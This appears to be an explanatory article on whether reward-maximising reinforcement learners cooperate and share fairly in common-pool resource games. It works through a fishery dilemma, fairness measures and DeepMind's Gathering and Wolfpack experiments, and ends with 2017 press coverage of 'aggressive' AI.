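# Do reward-maximising agents learn to cooperate and share fairly in resource-sharing games?

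## Sharing a resource as a game, and what a reward-maximising learner is

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training gradually adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward it receives. An agent trained this way is called reward-maximising, a term that describes its training and implies nothing about motives.

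Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several reward-maximising learners in the same environment, usually with a separate reward for each, so their interests can clash. Researchers often study this clash in games about a shared resource, such as fish in a lake or apples in an orchard. The agents may hold back so that the resource lasts, use it up, or drive one another away. Social scientists use such games as models of human communities. The games also matter in practice because, as *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) points out, AI agents increasingly act on their own among other agents, for example when they trade or draw on a common resource.

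### Common-pool resources and public goods

A common-pool resource is hard to fence off, and whatever one user consumes is gone for the others. Examples in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) include fisheries, pastures, groundwater, irrigation systems and access to geosynchronous orbit. A renewable resource of this kind has a stock (the fish in the lake) and a flow (the new fish each season). The flow depends on the size of the stock, so heavy fishing today shrinks everyone's later catch. Depletion through such overuse is usually called the tragedy of the commons, after a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin.

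A public good, such as street lighting, is also open to all, but it exists only if some people pay for it. One person's use of the light takes nothing from anyone else. The temptation is to free-ride, which means enjoying the light while the neighbours pay for it.

Sharing a resource is similar to contributing to a public good. A fisherman who leaves a fish in the lake gives something up so that everybody has more fish next season.

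### A fishery in two rounds

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates a fishery in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. When the lake is full, the agents can catch at most 10 tons each without reducing the next month's stock. A version with only two rounds and two choices is small enough to work out by hand.

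Five agents share 100 fish. In the first round, each takes either 10 (restraint) or 20 (greed). The remaining stock then doubles, up to a cap of 100. In the second and last round, the agents split the stock equally, so each makes only one decision in the game.

If all five agents show restraint, together they take 50 and leave 50. The 50 left doubles to 100, each agent gets another 20, and everyone ends with 30. If one agent is greedy, the group takes 60 and leaves 40. The 40 doubles to 80, and each agent gets another 16, so the greedy agent ends with 36 and the other four with 26 each. The remaining cases can be calculated the same way.

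| Greedy agents | Fish left, then doubled | Second-round share | Restrained agent's total | Greedy agent's total | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 → 100 | 20 | 30 | – | 150 |
| 1 | 40 → 80 | 16 | 26 | 36 | 140 |
| 2 | 30 → 60 | 12 | 22 | 32 | 130 |
| 3 | 20 → 40 | 8 | 18 | 28 | 120 |
| 4 | 10 → 20 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 110 |
| 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 | – | 20 | 100 |

An agent that switches from 10 to 20 always gains 6, however many of the others are greedy. Its payoff rises from 30 to 36 if the other four are restrained, and from 14 to 20 if they are greedy. But each switch lowers the group's total payoff by 10, so if all five agents switch, each ends with 20 instead of 30.

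This is the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of its kind. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes it with two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both testified.

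Game theorists label the four payoffs R, T, P and S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, spell them out as the reward of mutual cooperation (R), the temptation to defect against a cooperator (T), the punishment of mutual defection (P) and the "sucker" outcome of cooperating with a defector (S). In the fishery restraint is cooperation and greed is defection, which gives:

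- R = 30, when all five show restraint
- T = 36, for one greedy agent among four restrained ones
- P = 20, when all five are greedy
- S = 14, for one restrained agent among four greedy ones

With five players, T and S need a convention, because an agent's payoff depends on how many of the others defect. Here T is the payoff to a lone defector among four cooperators, and S is the payoff to a lone cooperator among four defectors. When only one agent is greedy, its four neighbours get 26, which doesn't equal T, R, P or S. The order T > R > P > S is that of the Prisoner's Dilemma, though a game in which cooperating takes many steps needs a more careful test.

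The problem arises because the agent that catches a fish keeps all of it but bears only a fifth of the resulting loss. A fish caught in the first round is worth 1 to the catcher. Left in the water, it would have become two fish in the second round, so the group loses 2. The five agents share that loss equally, at 0.4 each. The catcher therefore gains 0.6 on every extra fish, or 6 on ten of them, while each of the other four loses 0.4 per fish.

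The incentives change if one owner has the whole lake. Each fish taken early gains the owner 1 but loses 2 later, so self-interest alone leads the owner to leave 50 fish in the water, taking 50 now and 100 afterwards. Leaving more than 50 would gain nothing, since the stock cannot grow past 100. Perolat and colleagues found the same thing when they trained an agent alone on a small map where apples grow back only if some are left nearby. The agent learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible policy.

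### The fishery as a Markov game

Researchers describe such situations as Markov games. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all players' actions, and a reward function for each player. In the fishery, the state is the round and the number of fish, the actions are 10 and 20, the rule is the doubling, and a player's reward in a round is the number of fish it gets. In larger games, a player may see only part of the state, such as the part of the map in front of it.

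A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. "Take 20 when the lake is full" is a policy, and so is "take 20 with probability 0.3". The return is the sum of the agent's rewards over an episode, possibly with less weight on later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps later still counts for 0.86. *Reinforcement Learning* also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

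An agent sharing this fishery with four restrained neighbours gets more from greed than from restraint however much it values the future, so short-sightedness does not explain the overfishing. Restraint returns 10 + 20γ and greed returns 20 + 16γ. The difference is 10 − 4γ, which falls from 10 for an agent with no regard for the future to 6 for one that values later fish fully. Patience does matter for a sole owner, who compares 50 + 100γ from restraint with the 100 fish available at once and shows restraint whenever γ is above 0.5. With n agents, a fish left in the water returns 2γ/n to the agent that left it, which is less than 1 at any discount factor when there are three or more agents. These results assume that the game stops after the second round. The arithmetic is different if the agents meet again and can answer greed with greed.

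An agent's best response is the policy that gives it the highest expected return while the other agents' policies stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing only its own policy. The fishery has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which all five agents are greedy. An agent that switched to restraint while the others stayed greedy would get 14 fish instead of 20. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and this one leaves every agent 10 fish worse off than if all five showed restraint.

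### How an independent learner improves

An agent in training usually does not have the table of payoffs and has to learn the payoffs by fishing. An independent learner uses only its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. There are two common methods.

Q-learning keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step runs like this:

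1. The agent looks at the state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability it picks at random, so that it keeps trying alternatives.
2. It receives its reward r and sees the next state s′.
3. It adds r to the discounted value of the best action in s′. This sum is the target.
4. It moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

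Suppose an agent in the fishery starts with an estimate of 25 for both actions, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1, while the other four agents show restraint. It takes 20 fish and finds 80 in the lake next round, a state it has already learned to value at 16. The target is 20 + 16 = 36, so the estimate for greed rises to 26.1. Later it takes 10 fish, the target is 30, and the estimate for restraint rises to 25.5. From then on it prefers greed. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates. Leibo and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units.

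Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly and, in their simplest form, don't estimate the value of individual actions. The agent plays an episode, adds up its return, and raises the probability of the actions it took if the return was better than usual, or lowers it if the return was worse. Over many episodes, this amounts to gradient ascent on expected return. Let p be the probability that an agent takes 20, and q the same probability for each of the others. The agent's expected return is 30 + 6p − 16q. It controls only the 6p term, so learning moves p towards 1. If all five agents start from the same p and learn together, each one's expected return is 30 − 10p, which falls as p rises, even though each agent's change would increase its own return if the others stayed the same.

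Both methods come from the single-agent case, where the surroundings follow fixed rules. When other agents are also learning, the rules each learner faces are no longer fixed. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that the rule determining a learner's next state depends on the other agents' policies, so it changes whenever those policies do. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes this as a moving target problem: the same action in the same observed state can bring different rewards at different times. In the fishery, taking 20 from a full lake returns 36 while the others are restrained, but 20 once they have become greedy. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) explains that the mathematical guarantees that single-agent methods converge no longer apply.

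Besides making estimates noisy, changes in the neighbours' behaviour can lead a Q-learner to cooperate because its estimates are out of date. Greed earns 6 more than restraint at any given moment, but a Q-learner compares values it learned at different times. Suppose an agent last tried restraint when its neighbours were restrained, and recorded a value near 30. The neighbours have since turned greedy, and its own greed now earns 20. Because 30 is higher, the agent returns to restraint, earns 14, and continues until its estimate falls below 20, which takes many more episodes.

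A central learner could choose for all the agents, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with two actions each have 32 joint actions, and with the eight catch sizes that Bharadwaj and colleagues allow in their version of the fishery, they have 32,768. A central learner also needs a single reward. If the designer adds up the five catches, the central learner is in the position of the sole owner and has no dilemma. Independent learners are useful for studying what happens between separate agents. Each agent's surroundings change as the others learn, and Leibo and colleagues defend this as part of what is being studied.

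### Ideal maximisers, trained learners and instructed models

People who ask what a reward-maximising agent does with a shared resource may mean any of three questions, and evidence on one is often weak evidence on the others.

They may be asking what an ideal maximiser would do, one that knows the game and never miscalculates. Answering that requires a proof. In the two-round fishery, an ideal maximiser takes 20, because 20 is better whatever the others do. In longer games, the answer depends on how the other players will respond, and there can be several equilibria.

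The question may instead be what a particular learning algorithm converges to, if it converges. Only analysis of that algorithm or an experiment can settle this. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained five independent Q-learners on the fishery with monthly catches and tested them over twelve months. Under the best rule that all five could follow, each agent takes 10 tons a month from a full lake and earns 120 tons over the year. The trained agents asked for more than 40 tons each on average, emptied the lake in the first month, and got 20 tons each. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same kind of learner ended up always defecting. Yet Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis of idealised Q-learners, with infinitely small learning steps, which may never settle in the Prisoner's Dilemma and can average more than the equilibrium payoff. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating trained agents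 as an approximation to the rational agent of economics, which is reasonable as long as someone checks how close the approximation is in the game being studied.

The last possibility is a language model that is only instructed to maximise something. It has not been trained on the game's rewards, so its behaviour comes from its earlier training and how it interprets the prompt. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to four agents that had been fishing together for three months, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The newcomer's prompt told it to maximise its own profit and to be indifferent to the welfare of the others. In one run it took a large catch at first, then cut back after talking with the other four. A trained Q-learner has no such conversation, and an ideal maximiser would change course only if the conversation changed what it expected to gain. An empty lake is not good evidence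 of maximising either, because some of the weaker models fished it out in the first month under neutral instructions. Piatti and colleagues attributed most such failures to the models' poor grasp of how their catches would affect the stock later.

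## What counts as cooperation and what counts as fairness

In the two-round fishery, cooperation means taking 10 fish instead of 20. An agent that walks around a map for a thousand steps has no such simple choice, so researchers have to decide which of its policies to call cooperative. They then have to show that the game sets each agent's interest against the group's.

### When a game is a social dilemma

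For two players, Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma if its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

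With the payoffs given earlier (R = 30, T = 36, P = 20, S = 14), the fishery meets the conditions. Greed (T > R) and fear (P > S) are both present, each by a margin of 6 fish. If T were 50, the third condition would fail, because two agents alternating between 50 and 14 would average 32 fish each, more than the 30 they would get if both always showed restraint.

Greed and fear are separate reasons to defect, and some games have only one of them. In Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, S = 1, P = 0), an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator but does better to cooperate with a defector. In Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, S = 0, P = 1), nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, and the only reason to defect is the worry that the other player will. A credible promise from the partner would remove that worry, but it wouldn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent still gains by defecting against a cooperator.

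### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one called cooperative and the other defecting. From at least one state, the expected returns of these policies must satisfy the four inequalities. R is now the return of a cooperative policy that plays a whole episode with another cooperative policy, and T, P and S are redefined in the same way.

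Nobody can work out these returns by hand for a game on a map, so Leibo and colleagues estimate them by simulation. The result is an empirical payoff matrix. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while after two hits. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train agents in many variants of the game. In some, apples are plentiful and removals short. In others, apples are scarce and removals long.
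2. Call the policies from the plentiful variants cooperative, because they rarely fire, and those from the scarce variants defecting, because they fire often.
3. Draw one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player, and let them play an episode in each of the four combinations.
4. Enter the returns in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
5. Repeat with new draws until the averages settle, then check the inequalities.

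The table represents the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. It leaves out how hard each policy is to learn, which matters a good deal in Gathering.

Agents can fire more or less often, so the labels in step 2 need cut-offs. Leibo and colleagues measure aggressiveness as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. They label a policy cooperative if its aggressiveness is below a lower cut-off and defecting if it is above a higher one. Policies in between get no label.

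The payoffs depend on where the researcher sets the cut-offs for restraint and greed. Suppose agents in the fishery could take any catch from 10 to 20. If all five take 12, each ends with 28, and if all five take 18, each ends with 22. A researcher who used those catches as the examples of restraint and greed would still find a dilemma, but a milder one than with payoffs of 30 and 20.

### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

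With five agents and two policies, there are 32 combinations, too many for a readable table. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots an agent's return against x, the number of other agents that cooperate. The curve C(x) shows the agent's return if it cooperates, and D(x) shows its return if it defects.

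In the fishery, a restrained agent gets C(x) = 14 + 4x fish and a greedy agent gets D(x) = 20 + 4x, where x is the number of restrained co-players. Each restrained co-player adds 4 fish to the agent's total whether or not the agent is restrained. Greed always yields 6 more fish than restraint, so the equilibrium is universal greed, at x = 0. This comparison has to hold the co-players' choices fixed. A lone greedy agent ends with 10 more fish than each of its neighbours, but it gained only 6 by switching, because its own second-round share fell from 20 to 16.

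*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extends the definition to n players. On the two curves, C(n − 1) must exceed both D(0) and C(0), so that a player does better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when that player cooperates alone. D must also lie above C when many co-players cooperate (greed), when few do (fear), or both. The paper drops the condition about taking turns. The benchmark suite *SocialJax* (2025) uses the same conditions and diagrams to check its games.

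Instead of using thresholds to identify cooperators and defectors, Hughes and colleagues created them by changing the environment. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster with more apples nearby, they made cooperators by barring some agents from picking in sparse areas. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone clears waste from the water supply, they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and encouraged the others to cooperate with a small group reward. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts, telling some copies of the language model GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. Its version of Cleanup showed greed without fear, as in Chicken. A lone cooperator among defectors earned more than a defector in a group with no cooperators, because no apples grow without cleaning.

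*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of a dilemma, under which the group's total reward must rise every time one more agent cooperates. The fishery meets this definition, but the game Externality Mushrooms does not, although it looks like a dilemma. In that game, five agents choose between red mushrooms, which give the eater a reward of 1, and green ones, which give a reward of 2 split among everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

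Eating a green mushroom can serve an agent's own interest even though the eater gets only 0.4, because it leads to more green mushrooms and the agent also collects a share when its co-players eat those. Willis and colleagues found that agents generally did better with the cooperative policies, and that the group's total peaked with one defector. Agents trained in the full group from the start still ate almost only red mushrooms. They earned little because they failed to learn what was in their own interest, which is a different problem from a social dilemma and needs a different remedy.

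### Measuring the outcome

An agent's own return is a poor guide to how the group is doing. Perolat and colleagues therefore proposed four measures. Let Gᵢ be the undiscounted return of agent i, n the number of agents and H the number of steps in the episode. Averaged over episodes, the measures are:

- Efficiency = (G₁ + … + Gₙ) / H, the group's reward per step.
- Equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Gᵢ), which is one minus the Gini coefficient.
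- Sustainability = (t₁ + … + tₙ) / n, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward. A late average means that the resource lasted.
- Peace = (nH − steps that agents spend removed from the game) / H, the average number of agents in play.

A further measure is the return of the worst-off agent, min Gᵢ. Making that return as large as possible is called maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls. In the fishery an episode has two steps, and the measures come out like this:

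| Greedy agents | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 26 |
| 2 | 65 | 0.91 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 5 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 20 |

Peace is 5 in every row, because these agents cannot remove one another.

With one greedy agent, that agent gets 36 fish and the other four get 26 each. The greedy agent's return differs from each of the others by 10, which adds up to 80 when each pair is counted in both directions. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 140 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.057, so equality is 0.94. If all five agents are greedy, each gets only 20 fish, yet equality rises to 1 because it measures how evenly the fish are divided, regardless of how many each agent gets.

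The worst-off agent's return separates those two cases, but it rises from 14 to 20 when the last restrained agent turns greedy, even though the group's total falls. Sustainability barely changes because it counts the rounds in which an agent gets something, not how much the agent gets. This doesn't matter in games where every reward is one apple, but in the fishery the measure doesn't show that four greedy agents leave only 10 fish in the lake.

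*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) shows, in a larger game called Cleanup, that two outcomes can be almost equally efficient but differ widely in fairness. A language model wrote a single program to control all ten agents, so the figures illustrate the measures and not what self-interested learners do. When a second model tuned the set-up for efficiency, the group earned 3.20 per step, equality was 0.55 and the worst-off agent's return was −211. When it tuned the set-up for the worst-off agent, the group earned 3.16 per step, equality was 0.98 and the lowest return was 290.

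Agents lose a point when they clean in Gallego's version, so returns can be negative, and equality can then fall below 0 or rise above 1. Returns of 10 and −6 give an equality of −1, and returns of −10 and −2 give 1.33. In one failed run, every agent cleaned and none ate. The group lost 2.87 points per step, and equality was 1.00.

### Other meanings of fair

Equal returns may seem unfair when some agents did more of the work. Suppose one agent clears eight patches of waste, another clears two, and 20 apples grow. An equal split gives each agent 10, while a split in proportion to contribution gives them 16 and 4 and has an equality of only 0.70. Equality can also be high when the agent that contributed least gains most. In the fishery with one greedy agent, the agent that left the fewest fish in the water ends with the most, but equality is still 0.94. Guo and colleagues observed this pattern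 of gains in a mixed team of five language models, where those that cleaned least gained most.

Contribution is hard to measure, though. In the Clean Up game that Willis and colleagues use, the river gets cleaner only if at least two agents work on it at once. An agent cleaning alone puts in a lot of effort but produces no apples, so sharing in proportion to contribution requires deciding whether to count effort or apples produced.

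Envy-freeness depends on how each agent values the allocations. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) defines a division as envy-free if no agent prefers another's allocation. Suppose one agent gets a trout it values at 9, another gets a perch it values at 5, and each values the other's fish at 1. Neither envies the other, but equality is 0.86. If each agent instead values its own fish at 4 and the other's at 6, their returns are equal, but both are envious and would gain by swapping. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neither property implies the other, and cites experiments in which equality often predicted people's judgements of fairness better than envy-freeness did.

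In most apple games, an apple is worth 1 to everybody, so envy-freeness and equality are equivalent if only the apples count. This may be why the terms get mixed up. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) defines envy-freeness as a small difference between agents' welfare. By that definition, the division of the trout and the perch is not envy-free, even though neither agent wants to trade.

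The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the agents' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose two agents can share 100 fish if they agree, and otherwise the first gets 40 from its own pond and the second gets nothing. If x is the first agent's share, the product (x − 40)(100 − x) is largest at x = 70, so the split is 70 to 30, with an equality of 0.80. Each agent gains 30 from the deal, whereas under an even split the first would gain 10 and the second 50.

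John Nash proved in 1950 that his bargaining solution is the only one that wastes nothing, treats identical positions identically, ignores the units in which each agent's payoff is measured, and stays the same when unchosen options are removed. Ignoring units is an advantage over equality, which is meaningless if the agents' rewards are on different scales. The obvious objection is that the solution gives more to an agent with a stronger fallback, however the agent got it. In the fishery, if the fallback is that every agent is greedy, the product of gains, which the solution maximises, is 100,000 when all agents show restraint and 20,736 when one is greedy, so here the Nash solution favours both restraint and equality.

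Some learning methods build fairness into what they maximise. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the lowest return, the product of returns, and a weighted sum that gives poorer agents more weight. All three reward a larger total as well as a more even split, so they rank 30 fish each above 20 each, while a measure of equality alone would score them the same.

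Fairness can also concern who decides. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) looks at each agent's share in the group's decisions. For example, two agents might toss a coin to decide whose favourite fishing spot to use. The winner gets 10 if it is the first agent and 4 if it is the second, and the loser gets nothing. The agents have an equal say, but their average returns are 5 and 2. To equalise the returns, they would have to use the second agent's spot five times out of seven.

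### Clumsiness, peace and punishment

Perolat and colleagues report that untrained agents in their apple game move at random, leave plenty of apples on the map, and score well on efficiency and sustainability. Judging cooperation by a low harvest would count these agents as cooperative, although they leave apples mainly because they are bad at collecting them. A better behavioural test is whether agents hold back when they are able to harvest. In a similar game, Willis and colleagues found that their defecting policies typically took the last apple in a patch, after which nothing grows back, while the cooperative ones held back more.

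Peace is also an unreliable sign of cooperation. The agents in the apple game soon learned to stop using the beam that removes others from play, so peace rose steadily, and then they stripped the map of apples. Later they fired more and the apples recovered, because fewer agents were picking at any one time. Perolat and colleagues also drew a Schelling diagram for agents early in training, with firing and not firing as the two choices. Each additional agent that did not fire lowered the others' returns, so firing was a poor mark of defection at that point, though it is a sensible one in Gathering.

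Punishment also makes it harder to define cooperation. Hughes and colleagues let agents fine one another, with the punisher losing 1 and the target losing 50. In Harvest, a single agent trained to dislike earning less than others could get heavy harvesters to hold back by fining them, though the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. In the fishery, an agent gains 6 by being greedy, so if its chance of being fined 50 exceeds 12 per cent, it earns more by holding back. Its restraint is then self-interested. This behaviour counts as cooperation in the game without fines, but the game with fines may no longer be a dilemma. Researchers who report cooperation in such an experiment should say which of the two games they mean and subtract the fines from the group's return.

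Uneven effort is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either free-riding or sensible specialisation. Guo and colleagues calculate an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. It is 5 if five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. They read a fall in this number as specialisation if total cleaning and returns do not fall with it, and as free-riding if both do.

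### Does cooperation need intention?

In everyday speech, someone who helps by accident has not cooperated. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) gives a formal version of this view. A group cooperatively intends an outcome if its members have intentions that, when carried out together, bring the outcome about. An agent that merely predicts what the others will do and plans its own catch around that is coordinating with them, not cooperating. By this standard, the random apple-pickers are not cooperating, and an agent that holds back only to avoid a fine is a doubtful case at best.

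Most work on learning agents defines cooperation without reference to intention. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a policy cooperative if it forms a cooperative pair with at least one partner policy. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) looks for cooperation among agents that each pursue their own survival, and measures it only at the level of the whole system. There is a strong case for this approach with independent learners, because requiring shared intentions would rule out cooperation among them by definition. Effects on others can also be compared across small neural networks, language models and people.

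In *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each agent estimates a co-player's intention by comparing the effect of the co-player's action with the predicted effects of the other actions the co-player could have taken. This improves on looking at the outcome alone, because the co-player gets no credit for a result that would have happened anyway. The method still measures effects, however, so an agent that moves away from an apple at random could score as kind.

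In practice, describing an agent's restraint as intentional adds a prediction about what the agent will do when circumstances change. Researchers can test that prediction without settling whether a network has intentions. They can make the agent more skilful, take away the punisher, or put it among co-players it can safely exploit, and see whether the restraint lasts. The random apple-pickers failed the first test, because they emptied the map as they became better at finding apples.

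## Scarcity and aggression between two learners

An agent that shares a resource can gain by taking more of it, as in the fishery, or by driving its rivals away. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested whether independent learners would start attacking each other without direct reward for it. They used Gathering, the two-player apple game described earlier, and a hunting game called Wolfpack.

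### Few apples, long removals

In Gathering, each agent sees only 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. At every step it moves, turns, fires its beam or stands still. Picking an apple earns a reward of 1. The apple grows back after a fixed number of steps, however many others are left, so the agents can't destroy the supply by overharvesting, as they can in the fishery. Hitting a rival twice with the beam tags it, which removes it from the game for a fixed time. Tagging brings no reward to either agent, so it helps an agent only if it lets that agent pick more apples.

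Both agents were deep Q-learners, which use a neural network instead of a table. They began by acting at random, and the share of random actions fell gradually to 10 per cent. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and training in Gathering lasted 40,000 episodes.

Leibo and colleagues trained separate pairs of agents, varying how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. The agents fired their beams more when apples grew back slowly and when a tagged rival stayed out for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

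An invented example shows why both settings matter. Suppose one apple grows back every 10 steps and the two agents take turns picking, so each gets one every 20 steps. An agent needs 20 steps to line up the two shots that remove its rival, and it loses one apple because it picks nothing during that time. While the rival is gone, the agent gets every apple, which is one extra for each 20 steps. A 20-step removal therefore only makes up for the lost apple, while a 100-step removal gives the agent five extra apples.

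When apples grow back faster than the two agents can pick them, each agent's harvest depends on how fast it can walk, and removing its rival doesn't increase that harvest. Leibo and colleagues found that agents in very rich environments did not learn to attack, even when they weighted future rewards heavily.

The length of removal is called the "conflict cost". The term is easy to misread because a long removal harms the agent that gets hit but makes hitting a rival more rewarding.

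Firing can also be a defence. When both agents are aggressive, they typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires back gets none. Both greed and fear are therefore reasons to fire, and most of the social dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Hunting together or alone

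In Wolfpack, two learners play wolves that chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. Each gets more if both are there, because a lone wolf might lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can protect it. Cooperation means hunting together, and defection means hunting alone. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture, which lies between one and two.

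That average rose when the reward for joint captures was larger or the capture radius was wider. The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. In some runs they found each other first and then went after the prey, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited nearby for its partner. A larger reward gives each wolf more reason to hunt with the other. The effect of the radius is harder to interpret, because a wider circle will more often contain both wolves even if they are hunting separately.

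Depending on the settings, Wolfpack's payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. Leibo and colleagues found that changing the learners had different effects in Wolfpack and Gathering, even though some versions of the two would look like the same game from their payoff tables alone.

### Patience, memory and network size

They varied three properties of the agents, with these effects:

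| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

In Gathering, an agent that attacks spends time aiming now and collects extra apples later. Leibo and colleagues think this is probably why more patient agents, those with higher discount factors, fired more. The result may seem odd because people often blame short-sightedness for conflict over resources.

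In the earlier example, with a removal of 100 steps, the five extra apples arrive 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 steps after the successful shot. At a discount factor of 0.99, the default in the study, they are worth about 3.1 apples at the moment of the shot, well above the one apple the agent gave up. At 0.9 they are worth only 0.4, so the agent does better to ignore its rival and keep picking.

This explanation doesn't carry over to Wolfpack, where agents with a higher discount factor hunted alone more often. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up a small reward now for a larger one later, so a higher discount factor should make it wait more. Leibo and colleagues don't explain the result. One guess, which the experiment does not test, is that a higher discount factor makes the value of an action depend on events further ahead, which are harder to predict. That could make agents slower to learn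 to hunt together, which is more difficult than hunting alone.

Patience can also support cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested reinforcement learners cooperate if they value the future over short-term temptation. This is compatible with the result in Gathering, because patience favours whichever behaviour brings more reward later. If defecting reduces an agent's later reward, because a partner retaliates or the resource shrinks, a patient agent has a reason to cooperate. In Gathering, the apples always grow back, and the delayed benefit comes from tagging.

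A deep Q-learning agent keeps a record of recent steps, trains its network on random samples from that record, and discards the oldest steps as new ones arrive. Leibo and colleagues compared records of 100,000 and one million steps, which hold roughly the last 100 and 1,000 episodes. Agents with the larger record defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because they had more experience of the other agent's behaviour. In Gathering, that experience would help an agent dodge the beam more than aim it, and in Wolfpack, it would give the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

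However, a larger record also includes older steps, some from when the other agent had a different policy. A Q-learner with outdated estimates can go back to cooperating when cooperation is no longer rewarding. The study doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of more experience.

Larger networks defected more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. In both games, they did more of the behaviour that required coordinating with the other agent's movements. In Gathering, that behaviour was tagging a rival, which requires an agent to track a moving target and line up its beam, while it can pick apples almost without regard to the other agent. In Wolfpack, it was joint hunting, which requires an agent to track its partner, while a lone wolf can simply chase the prey.

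This is the study's most important result, because a payoff table can't represent it. The result also makes peaceful behaviour between agents with small networks in Gathering weak evidence of restraint. Some of those agents may have left their rivals alone because they never learned to aim well, like the untrained apple-pickers described earlier.

### Does greater intelligence make agents more aggressive?

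Much of the press coverage in 2017 drew a simpler conclusion. OODA Loop's *Google's new AI has learned to become highly aggressive in stressful situations* (2017) quoted a ScienceAlert article that said sabotage, greed and aggression appeared only with more complex agents, and that more intelligent agents were better able to learn aggressive tactics. ScienceAlert also wrote that the system becomes highly aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose".

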